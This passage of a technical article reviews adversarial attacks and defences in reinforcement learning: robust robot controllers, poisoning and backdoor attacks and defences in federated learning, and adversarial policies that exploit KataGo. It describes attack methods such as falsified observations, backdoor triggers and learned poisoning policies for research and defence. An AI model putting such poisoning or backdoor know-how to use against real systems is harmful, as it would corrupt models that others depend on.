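| ATLA | 3,842 ± 475 | 3,927 ± 368 | 3,239 ± 294 | 3,663 ± 707 | 1,224 ± 770 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,178 ± 529 | 4,129 ± 78 | 3,966 ± 307 | 3,450 ± 178 | 2,248 ± 131 |
| WocaR | 4,156 ± 495 | 4,244 ± 157 | 4,093 ± 138 | 3,770 ± 196 | 2,722 ± 173 |
| **HalfCheetah**, ordinary | 7,117 ± 98 | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |
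| ATLA | 6,157 ± 852 | 6,164 ± 603 | 4,806 ± 392 | 5,058 ± 418 | 2,576 ± 548 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 ± 342 | 6,215 ± 346 | 5,226 ± 114 | 4,872 ± 379 | 3,840 ± 273 |
| WocaR | 6,032 ± 68 | 5,969 ± 149 | 5,319 ± 220 | 5,365 ± 54 | 4,269 ± 172 |
| **Ant**, ordinary | 5,687 ± 758 | 5,261 ± 1,005 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |
| ATLA | 5,359 ± 153 | 5,366 ± 104 | 4,136 ± 149 | 3,765 ± 101 | 220 ± 338 |
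| PA-ATLA | 5,469 ± 106 | 5,496 ± 158 | 4,124 ± 291 | 3,694 ± 188 | 2,986 ± 364 |
| WocaR | 5,596 ± 225 | 5,558 ± 241 | 4,339 ± 160 | 3,822 ± 185 | 3,164 ± 163 |

Each spread covers 50 episodes with a single controller, which the researchers chose for its middling robustness among at least 21 trained the same way. The spreads therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large. Among 21 WocaR controllers for Walker2d, the median score under the PA-AD attack was 2,722 and the best was 4,239.

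The most damaging attack depends on the controller, although Liu and colleagues call PA-AD the strongest known attack. On Ant, the ATLA controller scored 3,765 against SA-RL, the attack it had trained with, and only 220 against PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA controller scored 2,521 against PA-AD, which it had trained with, but 1,529 against SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL to all three robust controllers but less to the ordinary one.

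SA-RL and PA-AD choose from the same set of false readings, so the most damaging attack possible on a given controller is the same for both. Whichever attack does less damage falls short of that maximum by at least the difference in damage between the two. SA-RL fell short by at least 3,545 points on the Ant controller trained against it, and PA-AD by at least 992 points on the Hopper controller trained against it. A designer who tested each controller only with the attack used to train it would have overestimated its worst score by at least those amounts.

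On every robot, WocaR's lowest score was higher than the lowest scores of the other two methods. It could not overfit to a particular attacker because it never trained against one. Liang and colleagues suspect that PA-ATLA overfit on Walker2d, where its controller learned to hop on one leg, while WocaR's learned to keep its body low. Researchers are still developing new attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to guide how the attacker falsifies observations.

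### The cost of caution

Without an attack, the three robust controllers scored 12–15% below the ordinary one on HalfCheetah, 7–14% below on Walker2d and 2–6% below on Ant, but 4–14% above it on Hopper. Using the penalty for sharp changes as the only defence can lower the score far more. On HalfCheetah, it cut the score without an attack to 3,632, about half the ordinary controller's.

When robust controllers are compared with ordinarily trained ones, the table supports Liu and colleagues' complaint about excessive caution only when there is no attack. Under random errors, the weakest attack tested, every robust controller outscored the ordinary one on every robot. A designer who expects even moderately faulty sensors may therefore lose no performance by preparing for an attacker.

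The PA-ATLA controller for HalfCheetah has a higher average score than the ordinary one when more than about 16% of episodes involve PA-AD and the rest are free of attacks. For Ant, the threshold is about 4%.

WocaR lets the designer choose how much weight training gives to the worst-case value. Liang and colleagues trained controllers with 40 different weights and found that raising the weight improved the score under attack but lowered it when there was no attack. The designer has to choose the weight before knowing how often attacks will come.

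### Keeping several policies ready

PROTECTED, the method of Liu and colleagues, postpones that choice. The designer trains a small set of policies in advance, and the controller learns during use which of them works best against the attack it actually meets. Their target is regret in hindsight, which over *T* episodes is

Regret(T) = max_π Σₜ [J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)].

Here νₜ is the attacker's policy in episode *t*, πₜ is the policy that the controller uses, and J is the expected score.

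Liu and colleagues' impossibility result applies to a controller that can choose any policy. For any α below 1, no algorithm can keep expected regret below poly(S, A, H)T^α against every sequence of attacks. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the number of episodes, and "poly" stands for any polynomial. An algorithm that met this bound would reach a low average regret within a reasonable number of episodes, even on long tasks.

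The proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. At each step, one of two actions keeps the system in a good state and the other ruins the attempt. The reward comes only at the end. The attacker shows the defender the same meaningless reading at every step, and a failed attempt doesn't reveal which step went wrong. For a task with H steps, the defender has to find the one correct sequence among 2ᴴ, which is over a million for 20 steps. Liu and colleagues point out that this attacker disguises states as very different ones, so the result may not apply to small sensor errors on a smoothly moving robot.

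With a finite set of K policies, the problem becomes what statisticians call a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. PROTECTED uses a standard algorithm, EXP3:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. Pick a policy at random according to the weights and use it for a whole episode.
3. Divide its score by the probability of picking it, and add the result to that policy's running total.
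4. Recalculate each weight in proportion to exp(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning, and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for some policies being picked more often than others. A policy that the algorithm picks one time in ten gets ten times the credit for each episode, so its total grows at the right average rate.

If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the average regret satisfies

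E[Regret(T)]/T ≤ 2H√(K ln K / T) + Gap.

The first term is the score lost while learning which policy to use. With five policies, this term is about 20% of the maximum score after 800 episodes and about 2% after 80,000. Gap is the largest difference in score, over all attacks, between the best possible policy and the best policy in the set. A larger set can reduce Gap but takes longer to learn from.

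### Choosing the set

A policy is dominated, and not worth keeping, if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack. Suppose the only cases are no attack and a strong attack. Policy A scores 100 without an attack and 20 under the strong one, policy B scores 60 and 70, and policy C scores 75 and 40. Tossing a coin between A and B gives averages of 80 and 45, so C is dominated. A policy that scored 85 and 60 would be worth adding, because a mixture of A and B that averages 85 without an attack averages only about 39 under the strong one.

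PROTECTED builds its set one policy at a time. Each new policy is trained together with an attacker, and both are trained to maximise the new policy's lead over the best existing policy against that attacker. The attacker therefore favours attacks that the set handles poorly compared with what is possible, and these may be mild. Training stops once the largest lead falls below a chosen threshold δ, and the gap is then at most δ. In theory, training always stops after a finite number of rounds.

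That number can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. Liu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the state changes at random and the defender earns 1 at each step for matching the action to the state. At each step the attacker either reports the state truthfully or swaps the two labels. There are 2ᴴ patterns of truthful and swapped reports, and each needs its own policy. Any smaller set of policies has a gap of at least ¼ of one step's reward, and a very small set can do much worse. A single policy that guesses at every step earns half of the maximum on average, while a defender who knew the attacker's pattern could earn all of it.

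Simulated robots were easier to defend. Liu and colleagues used five policies for the results in the next table, but found that three were enough to beat the earlier methods under the PA-AD attack.

| PROTECTED | No attack | Random errors | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 ± 108 | 3,653 ± 57 | 3,332 ± 713 | 2,526 ± 682 | 2,896 ± 723 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 ± 31 | 6,309 ± 36 | 5,916 ± 790 | 6,085 ± 620 | 5,803 ± 857 |
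| HalfCheetah | 7,095 ± 88 | 6,297 ± 471 | 5,457 ± 385 | 5,089 ± 86 | 4,411 ± 718 |
| Ant | 5,769 ± 290 | 5,630 ± 146 | 4,683 ± 561 | 4,524 ± 79 | 4,312 ± 281 |

It beat the three earlier methods in every column except SA-RL on HalfCheetah, where WocaR did better. It also nearly eliminated the drop in score that caution causes on HalfCheetah when there is no attack, scoring 7,095 compared with the ordinary controller's 7,117. The improvements on Hopper are small compared with the spread of the scores.

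The most striking result is on Walker2d, where PROTECTED scored 6,319 without an attack and the best of its three rivals scored 4,178. Being less cautious than its rivals can't fully explain PROTECTED's lead, because an ordinary controller with no robust training scored only 4,472. RADIAL, a method that Liu and colleagues left out of their main table, scored 5,251 in Liang and colleagues' tests. Including it would cut the lead from 51% to 20%.

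Longer training may explain part of the lead. The first Walker2d policy trained for 2.5 million steps, and each of the other four started from its predecessor and trained for half as long, for a total of 7.5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the ordinary controller. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other methods get stuck on mediocre policies, while searching for policies that behave differently escapes them. They also let the bandit algorithm choose among the ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR controllers, which scored only 4,193 without an attack and 3,158 under PA-AD. Switching itself therefore probably didn't produce the gain, but the extra training could still have contributed.

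The main table gives PROTECTED's median Walker2d score under PA-AD as 5,803, but an appendix table gives it as 4,239 ± 295. The appendix figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the best WocaR result in the row above, including the spread, and the same is true for Ant.

### Whether an attacker can exploit the adaptation

Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows all the policies in the set and knows that the controller will adapt. The best attack that stays the same throughout is the one that minimises the score of whichever policy copes with it best:

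min_ν max_π J(π, ν), with π ranging over the set.

Adaptation lets the defender respond to the attacker's choice, which can only help the defender. The attacker can still search for the best attack with SA-RL or PA-AD, recalculating which policy does best before each update.

An attacker who keeps changing tactics might do better. The regret bound holds for any sequence of attacks, so the controller's average score can't fall far below what the set's most robust policy would have earned, but the controller can still fail many times in a row. Suppose policy A scores 100 per episode without an attack and 0 under one, while policy B scores 70 and 60. The attacker does nothing for 1,000 episodes, so the controller learns to use A, which then leads by 30,000 points. Once the attack begins, B gains 60 points per episode on A and needs 500 episodes to catch up. A controller that always uses the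 policy with the higher total so far would score 0 in all 500. Its own total over the 1,500 episodes would still be 100,000, the same as if it had used B from the start.

Liu and colleagues tested defences on Ant against attacks that switched on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED kept a higher average score than PA-ATLA and WocaR. An attacker who watched the weights and waited for the right moment would be a harder test than these timed or random attacks.

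Even against an attack that stayed the same, PROTECTED took up to 800 episodes to find the best policy. It changes its weights only between episodes, and Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) object in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that a self-driving car can't wait until after a crash to adapt. Their own method works within an episode. The controller estimates which true states could lie behind the reading it sees, given that an attacker chose that reading on purpose. Training rewards a high score without attacks and penalises the expected loss from being deceived. They report that this outperforms earlier methods on simulated robots, video games and a driving task.

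All of these methods are designed for an attacker who changes only the readings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied attacks that alter the robot's surroundings, and found that existing robust training methods may not suit them. Their defence first trains the controller with supervised learning, so that it doesn't fail completely when the attacks begin, and then trains it against an attacker.

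## A federated learning server trained against simulated attackers

The robot experiments used the same simulator for training and testing, so they could not test the fidelity condition. Li and colleagues trained a defence for federated learning in a small simulated system and then used it in a larger one with different data.

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Several hospitals, for example, could train a diagnostic model together while each keeps its own patients' records. Training runs in rounds:

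1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the devices.
2. Each device works out how to change the model's weights to lower the loss on its own data, and sends the result back as an update.
3. The server combines the updates and changes the shared model accordingly.

If wᵗ stands for the model's weights in round *t* and gᵢ for the update from device *i*, the new weights are

wᵗ⁺¹ = wᵗ − η · Aggr(g₁, …, gₖ),

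where η is a step size and Aggr is the aggregation rule, usually a simple average.

The server never sees the data behind an update, so it can't easily tell whether an attacker has manipulated it. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send any updates they choose, which is known as model poisoning. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model bad at everything. A backdoor attack preserves the model's ordinary accuracy but trains it to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, so defenders want it to be low.

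### Aggregation rules

With simple averaging, a single malicious device can move the shared model anywhere by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation rules try to prevent this:

- The median rule takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest few values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the smallest total.
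- Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit.
- FLTrust relies on a small set of trusted data held by the server.

Other defences work on the model after training. NeuroClip limits how strongly neurons can respond, and pruning removes suspicious ones.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a small example in which the median fails. Three honest devices send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, which average 0.1. Two malicious devices send −4 and −2. The average of all five is −1.14, and the median is −0.1. The median is much closer to the honest average, but it has the opposite sign, so the model still moves in the wrong direction. Existing proofs limited how far a robust rule's output could be from the honest average. As training nears its end, the honest average approaches zero, so even a small error can give the output the wrong sign.

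Robust rules can also lower ordinary accuracy when no single setting works well. Li and colleagues tried three limits for norm bounding against a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. With the loosest limit, ordinary accuracy was 63%, but backdoor accuracy reached almost 100%. The tightest limit cut backdoor accuracy to 44%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 36%. Their own defence uses the familiar rules and learns to adjust the settings during training.

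### The attacks labelled non-adaptive

Li and colleagues class four hand-designed attacks as non-adaptive. Inner product manipulation (IPM), from Xie and colleagues, sends a negative multiple of the average honest update. Local model poisoning (LMP) searches in each round for the updates that push the shared model furthest in the wrong direction. BFL, a federated backdoor attack, trains on both clean data and data containing the trigger. DBA, a distributed version, splits the trigger among several devices.

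Li and colleagues define a non-adaptive attack as one whose actions depend on neither the progress of training nor the defence. LMP doesn't fit either half of this definition. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, solve a new problem in every round:

maximise sᵀ(w − w′),

where *w* is the model that the server would produce without an attack, w′ is the one it produces with the attack, and *s* records whether each weight would have gone up or down. Both *w* and w′ depend on the server's aggregation rule, so the attacker works the defence into the calculation. (An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to assume one.) The attack also starts from the current shared model each time, so it is both defence-aware and state-responsive.

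Attackers do much more damage when they know the server's aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues measured these error rates, in percent, on MNIST when the attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices. The LMP attacker in this table knows the rule but can't see the honest devices' data or updates.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Random updates | LMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 |
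| Median | 6 | 6 | 28 |

*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same team, describes non-adaptive attacks as short-sighted and blind to the server's aggregation rule, and lists LMP among them. LMP does look only one round ahead, but it takes the aggregation rule into account. Calling it non-adaptive is easier to defend for the later experiments, because nobody redesigned LMP for the learned defence, whose settings change from round to round.

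IPM is also a mixed case. It responds to the state because it reverses the current round's gradient. Xie and colleagues also matched its size to the defence, using large updates against the median and small ones against Krum. Li and colleagues always used a factor of 2, so the size of their attack doesn't adapt to the defence. In practice, the "non-adaptive" attacks Li and colleagues used are hand-designed ones that don't plan ahead.

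### Attackers that plan ahead

Li and colleagues class two attacks as adaptive. Both use reinforcement learning, with each round of training as one step. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) introduced the untargeted one. Its attacker uses the models it receives from the server to estimate what the devices' data look like, builds a simulator from that estimate, and learns an attack policy in the simulator.

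Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, did the same for backdoors. Their attacker knows the server's defence, the training method, the number of devices and the share that takes part in each round. It doesn't know the honest devices' data, so it uses its own. The policy learns which settings to use for a hand-designed backdoor attack in each round, such as how much of the data contains the trigger.

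Against norm bounding, the learned attack reached nearly 100% backdoor accuracy after 220 rounds, while BFL never passed 50%. The learned backdoor also lasted longer. In another test, the attackers stopped after 100 rounds and honest training continued. At round 300, the learned backdoor still worked 80% of the time, while the other three in the comparison worked less than 40% of the time. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker planning ahead by simulating what the system would do later.

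### One round as a game

Li and colleagues treat federated training as a game in which the state is the shared model. In their main experiments, a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to 10 of the 100 devices, chosen at random.
2. The honest devices return ordinary updates, and the attacker chooses what any malicious ones return.
3. The defender decides how much to shrink large updates and how many extreme values to trim, and combines the rest into the next model.
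4. The defender applies NeuroClip or pruning to a copy of that model, at a strength it also chooses, and measures the copy's loss.

Training continues from the original model rather than the copy. The copy is there because a device may leave before the last round and take a finished model with it. For the same reason, the defender's reward counts the loss in every round.

The defence is a neural network that takes the last two hidden layers of the shared model as input and outputs three numbers. In principle it could set every weight of the shared model directly, but there would be far too many possible outputs for it to learn which ones work well.

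The defender doesn't know what kind of attacker it faces. Li and colleagues represent each possible attacker by a type ξ, which covers its goal, method and settings, such as the trigger and the answer the trigger should produce. The designer chooses a set of types and how often each one appears in pre-training.

### Learned attackers as stand-ins

No designer can list every attack in advance, so Li and colleagues use learned attackers to represent the missing ones. They give three reasons:

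1. Learned attackers pursue long-term goals, which makes them strong and more general than short-sighted attacks.
2. They can send any model update, so they can imitate any other attack that has the same goal.
3. They can combine existing attacks by learning how to set and mix them.

The claim about imitation holds only for an idealised attacker. To make training manageable, Li and colleagues also limited the attacker to choosing three numbers per round and made all its devices act alike. Such an attacker can't copy DBA, for example, because DBA has different devices insert different parts of the trigger.

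They limit the usual worst-case guarantee to "weaker" attacks with similar objectives, and treat the trained defence as a good starting point for adaptation. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had said more cautiously that such a defence could potentially protect against weaker attacks, without mentioning objectives.

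The added condition is needed because "weaker" only has a clear meaning when both attacks aim at the same kind of damage. A server can withstand a very strong attack on its model's accuracy and still miss a crude backdoor, which hardly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the trimmed mean kept 62% accuracy under LMP. Under BFL it kept 70%, but the backdoor worked every time.

Backdoor attacks also fit poorly with the assumption that the attacker and defender have opposed goals. In the 2023 version of the model, a backdoor attacker wants low loss on triggered data, and also on clean data so that nobody notices the attack. The defender wants low loss on clean data too. Pan and colleagues say that the backdoor game still satisfies the assumption, but that seems wrong for any change that improves the model on clean data and leaves the backdoor unchanged.

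### Pre-training

The server can't train its defence on the real system, so it builds a smaller simulation. Li and colleagues give it a small sample of real images, 100 for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, and use image generators to produce many more. The simulated system has 10 devices instead of 100 and trains for fewer rounds. If the number of malicious devices is unknown, the server assumes a bad case. If the trigger is unknown, it generates triggers designed to be as effective as possible.

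Pre-training then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Draw ten attack types from the set.
2. For each type, let the defence adapt to the current attacker for a few steps, starting from the shared starting policy.
3. Hold the adapted defence fixed and let the attacker train against it.
4. Train the defence a little further against the improved attacker.
5. Move the starting policy towards the average of the adapted defences.

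This method of learning a starting point is called meta-learning. The designer wants a policy that becomes good after a little practice against whichever attacker it faces, even if it isn't good at first.

### The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium

Let J(θ, φ, ξ) be the defender's expected total reward when the defence has settings θ and an attacker of type ξ follows policy φ. A standard way to handle unknown types is the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender chooses θ to maximise

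E_ξ[J(θ, φ*_ξ, ξ)].

Here φ*_ξ is the best response of an attacker of type ξ, and E_ξ is the average over types. The defence stays the same throughout, even if the attacker's behaviour gives its type away. Li and colleagues instead maximise

E_ξ E_τ[J(θ + η∇̂J(τ), φ*_ξ, ξ)],

where τ is a record of play against the attacker and η∇̂J(τ) is the adjustment that the defence makes after seeing it. The attacker's best response is now to the adjusted defence.

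The Bayesian and meta-Stackelberg rules can choose different defences. Suppose defence A fails 20% of the time against every type, and adaptation lowers this only to 18%. Defence B fails 30% of the time before adapting and 8% after. The Bayesian rule, which allows no adaptation, picks A, and the meta-Stackelberg rule picks B. The meta-Stackelberg formula doesn't count the attacks that succeed while B is still adapting, although they may matter a good deal to the people running the server.

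Both rules account for the worst attack of each type but average across types, which is a weaker aim than minimising the largest loss over all attacks. A defence could score well overall and still do badly against a type that the designer thought unlikely.

Li and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm gets within ε of a first-order equilibrium, where neither side can gain much from small changes. It needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations and 1/ε⁴ samples per iteration, so halving ε takes roughly 64 times as many samples in total. The proof relies on a condition from optimisation theory, which implies that if small changes can't improve an attack, it is the best attack overall. This comes close to assuming the strength condition, because it rules out an attacker who gets stuck on a mediocre attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation condition lacks theoretical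 justification, though earlier experiments gave it some support. Their own experiments use a simpler algorithm that skips some of the calculations to save time.

### Adapting to the real attacker

The defence adapts during the first 50 rounds of real training on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10. It records the shared model, the devices' updates and its own choices, estimates its reward, and adjusts its weights by reinforcement learning. PROTECTED, by comparison, only chooses among finished policies. A real server often waits up to 10 minutes for the devices to reply, which leaves time for the extra computation.

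Estimating the reward is difficult because the server can't measure the loss on data it doesn't have. Instead, it uses its generated images and adds others by inferring from the devices' updates which images probably produced them. It also searches the shared model for patterns that behave like triggers. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but reconstructing users' images at all still seems at odds with the main reason for using federated learning.

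### Results against familiar attacks

Li and colleagues pre-trained one defence on the four hand-designed attacks and on runs without an attack. The next table gives its results on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds, with ordinary accuracy first and backdoor accuracy second, both in percent. Without an attack, backdoor accuracy is normally about 10%, because a classifier with ten classes sometimes gives the attacker's answer by chance.

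| Attack | Simple average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 70.9 / 10.8 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 65.4 / 11.7 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 62.2 / 10.3 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 70.3 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 69.0 / 77.4 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
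| IPM and BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 64.2 / 100 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP and DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 73.1 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

The learned defence lost almost no accuracy without an attack, and it was the only one of the four that performed well in every row. Its advantage is clearest under DBA, although the backdoor still worked 28% of the time. The figures for FLTrust and NeuroClip are the same to four decimal places with no attack and under BFL, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

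Apart from the combinations, this test used attacks that the defence had been trained against. To test the argument for strong training attacks, the designer has to evaluate a defence on attacks that were absent from its training.

### Results against unseen attacks

Li and colleagues tested whether pre-training on one kind of attack prepared a defence for another. A defence pre-trained on hand-designed attacks adapted slowly to a learned untargeted attack on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. A second defence, pre-trained only on learned attacks, adapted quickly to LMP, a hand-designed attack, and did only slightly worse than a third defence pre-trained on both. The same pattern appeared with IPM, another hand-designed attack.

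This is good evidence that preparing for strong attackers helps against simpler ones with the same goal, and that the reverse doesn't hold. However, the learned attackers in some of these tests had less chance to adapt than the theory assumes. They trained before the first round, against the defence's starting policy, and the defence kept changing afterwards. In the equilibrium, the attacker plays a best response to the adapted defence.

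A further test used variants of the adaptive attacks. On MNIST, the defence pre-trained on learned attackers averaged 86.52% accuracy against the kind of attack used in pre-training, where the attacker controls three numbers. It averaged 86.92% against a version of LMP that sees the honest devices' updates in every round, and 87.21% against a learned attacker that controls only one number. With no attack, simple averaging gave 90.16%.

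Li and colleagues find it interesting that the defence did better against the unseen attacks. The worst-case argument predicts this result for the attacker with one control, because an attacker with three controls can do everything an attacker with one can. The differences are only 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. They could be due to chance, because the experiments used fixed random seeds and Li and colleagues report no spread between runs.

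### Backdoors the training did not cover

The results for backdoors are less clear-cut. The next table shows backdoor accuracy (%) on MNIST after 250 rounds. CRFL shrinks the updates and adds random noise.

| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Pre-trained on learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 82.6 | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| DBA | 43.9 | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| Learned backdoor | 99.0 | 89.9 | 21.0 |

The learned attack was by far the most damaging against Krum and CRFL. Against the defence trained on learned attacks, the hand-designed DBA did about as well as the learned attack, at 22.6% compared with 21.0%. CRFL, a much simpler defence, resisted DBA slightly better than the trained defence did.

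One reason may be that DBA had more malicious devices. By default, Li and colleagues gave it 20 and the other backdoor attacks 5. DBA also splits its trigger among devices, which the simulated attacker could not do. The training didn't fully cover DBA, which may be simpler than the learned attack but isn't clearly weaker.

Coverage failed more obviously when the defender didn't know the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues pre-trained the defence on triggers generated to be as effective as possible, then had a learned attacker use a plain fixed pattern. Backdoor accuracy was still close to 50% at the end of training. Training against the most effective triggers had not prepared the defence for an ordinary one that looked different. When the defender knew the trigger but not the answer it was meant to cause, the results were unstable because the defence sometimes guarded against the wrong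 answer.

Both results improved when the server reconstructed data and searched for triggers during use, because doing so gave it information about the actual attack that pre-training against stronger attacks could not supply.

Recent work adds to the kinds of attack the server would need to train against. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) proposes backdoors whose triggers draw on the meaning of an image, and *XFED* (2026) proposes model poisoning by devices that don't collude. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the same kind of meta-learning that Li and colleagues gave the defender. *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a defence that groups updates into clusters to counter poisoning that changes over time.

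### Similar attacks or weaker ones

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem about unseen attacks, their Proposition 1. Let V_seen be the defence's average reward, after adaptation, against *m* attacks from pre-training, and V_new its reward against a new one. Then

|V_new − V_seen| ≤ (2ηG²/m) Σᵢ ‖d_new − dᵢ‖ + ((1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)) ‖d_new − (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ‖.

H is the number of rounds, γ is the discount on later rewards, and G is the upper limit on how steeply the reward changes with the defence's settings. Each *d* describes how an attack behaves over a whole run and how the shared model responds. The double bars measure how different two such descriptions are, from 0 when they match exactly to 1 when a single run is enough to tell them apart with certainty.

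The right-hand side of the proposition's bound depends on how closely a new attack resembles the training attacks, not on how strong it is, so a strong attack can get a tighter bound than a weak one. For example, an attacker who takes over some devices and then sends only honest updates is as weak as possible, but this behaviour is far from any attack in the training set, so the proposition allows the defence to do much worse against it. The proposition therefore supports the claim that the defence generalises to similar attacks, but not the separate claim about weaker ones, which has to rest on the worst-case bound and its four conditions.

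Even for similar attacks, the bound is probably too loose to be useful. Suppose a new attack copies a familiar one, except that in each round it has a 5% chance of doing something the original never does. Over 200 rounds, the chance that they differ at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The distance between the two attacks is then almost 1, and if the familiar attack was the only one in pre-training, the second term alone is about as large as the greatest possible difference in reward. The defence might still handle the new attack well, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

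### What happened without adaptation

Li and colleagues tested each stage of the defence alone against IPM to find out whether it needed both. The table gives average accuracy in percent, after 250 rounds on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. The figures for both stages together come from their other IPM experiments, in which they pre-trained the defence on learned attackers for MNIST and on hand-designed attacks for CIFAR-10.

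| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, simple average | 90.16 | 70.82 |
| IPM, pre-training only | 61.25 | 12.80 |
| IPM, adaptation only | 41.34 | 37.55 |
| IPM, both stages | 89.51 | 68.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the defence with pre-training alone reached 12.80% accuracy under the IPM attack, which is close to guessing and slightly below the 13.69% for simple averaging. The ordinary trimmed mean reached 65.42%, even though the learned defence had trimming among its controls. IPM is one of the simpler attacks in the study, with a fixed factor and no planning.

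Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated system and the real one. That is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. They don't say which pre-trained policy they used. If it was trained only against learned attackers, its training didn't include IPM, which could have contributed. Meta-learning also selects a starting policy for how well it performs after adapting, so it may perform poorly before adapting, even in a perfect simulator. Training a defence for the worst case without meta-learning, then testing it in both systems, would separate these explanations.

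The results count against relying on a "good starting point" as a defence on its own. On MNIST, the pre-trained policy defended better than one that adapted from a random start. On CIFAR-10 it defended far worse, although in the separate experiment it adapted to within about 2 percentage points of the accuracy without an attack.

Another experiment tests fidelity more directly by varying the sample of real images from which the server generates its training data. With 100 images, the defence pre-trained on learned attackers kept 89.51% accuracy under IPM on MNIST. It kept 85.47% with 60 images and 69.02% with 20, which happened to include no 1s or 5s. Accuracy also fell, to 75.72%, when about 70% of the images showed the same digit. The attack was the same each time, so the differences of up to 20 points came from the quality of the server's data alone. The server also uses this data to estimate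 its rewards during adaptation, so some of the loss probably came from poorer feedback as well as a poorer simulator.

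## Go programs trained against the attack that beat them

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end.

Go avoids most of the complications of the federated learning case. Fidelity holds because a program trains on exactly the game it will later play. The goals are opposed because one player's win is the other's loss. Coverage holds because an attacker can make only legal moves, and the training opponent can make all of them too. The remaining doubt is about strength, meaning whether training finds nearly the best opponent for the finished program.

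### Learning by self-play

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo searches through likely continuations. The amount of search is usually measured in "visits", or search steps per move. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested moves match those found by the search and its estimates match the final results. KataGo plays its next games with the improved network.

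Self-play resembles worst-case training because the opponent improves whenever the program does. Idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, the training opponent is a copy of the program, which may be far from a best response to it. A program wins half its games against an identical copy no matter how many weaknesses they share, so its self-play results don't measure its worst case. If both copies misjudge the same rare kind of position, neither will steer the game towards it, and training may never correct the mistake.

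### An attacker trained against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such mistakes by training a program to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little, so it started against an early version without search. It faced a stronger opponent each time its win rate passed a threshold.

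The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo is bad at judging whether these "cyclic" groups are safe. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

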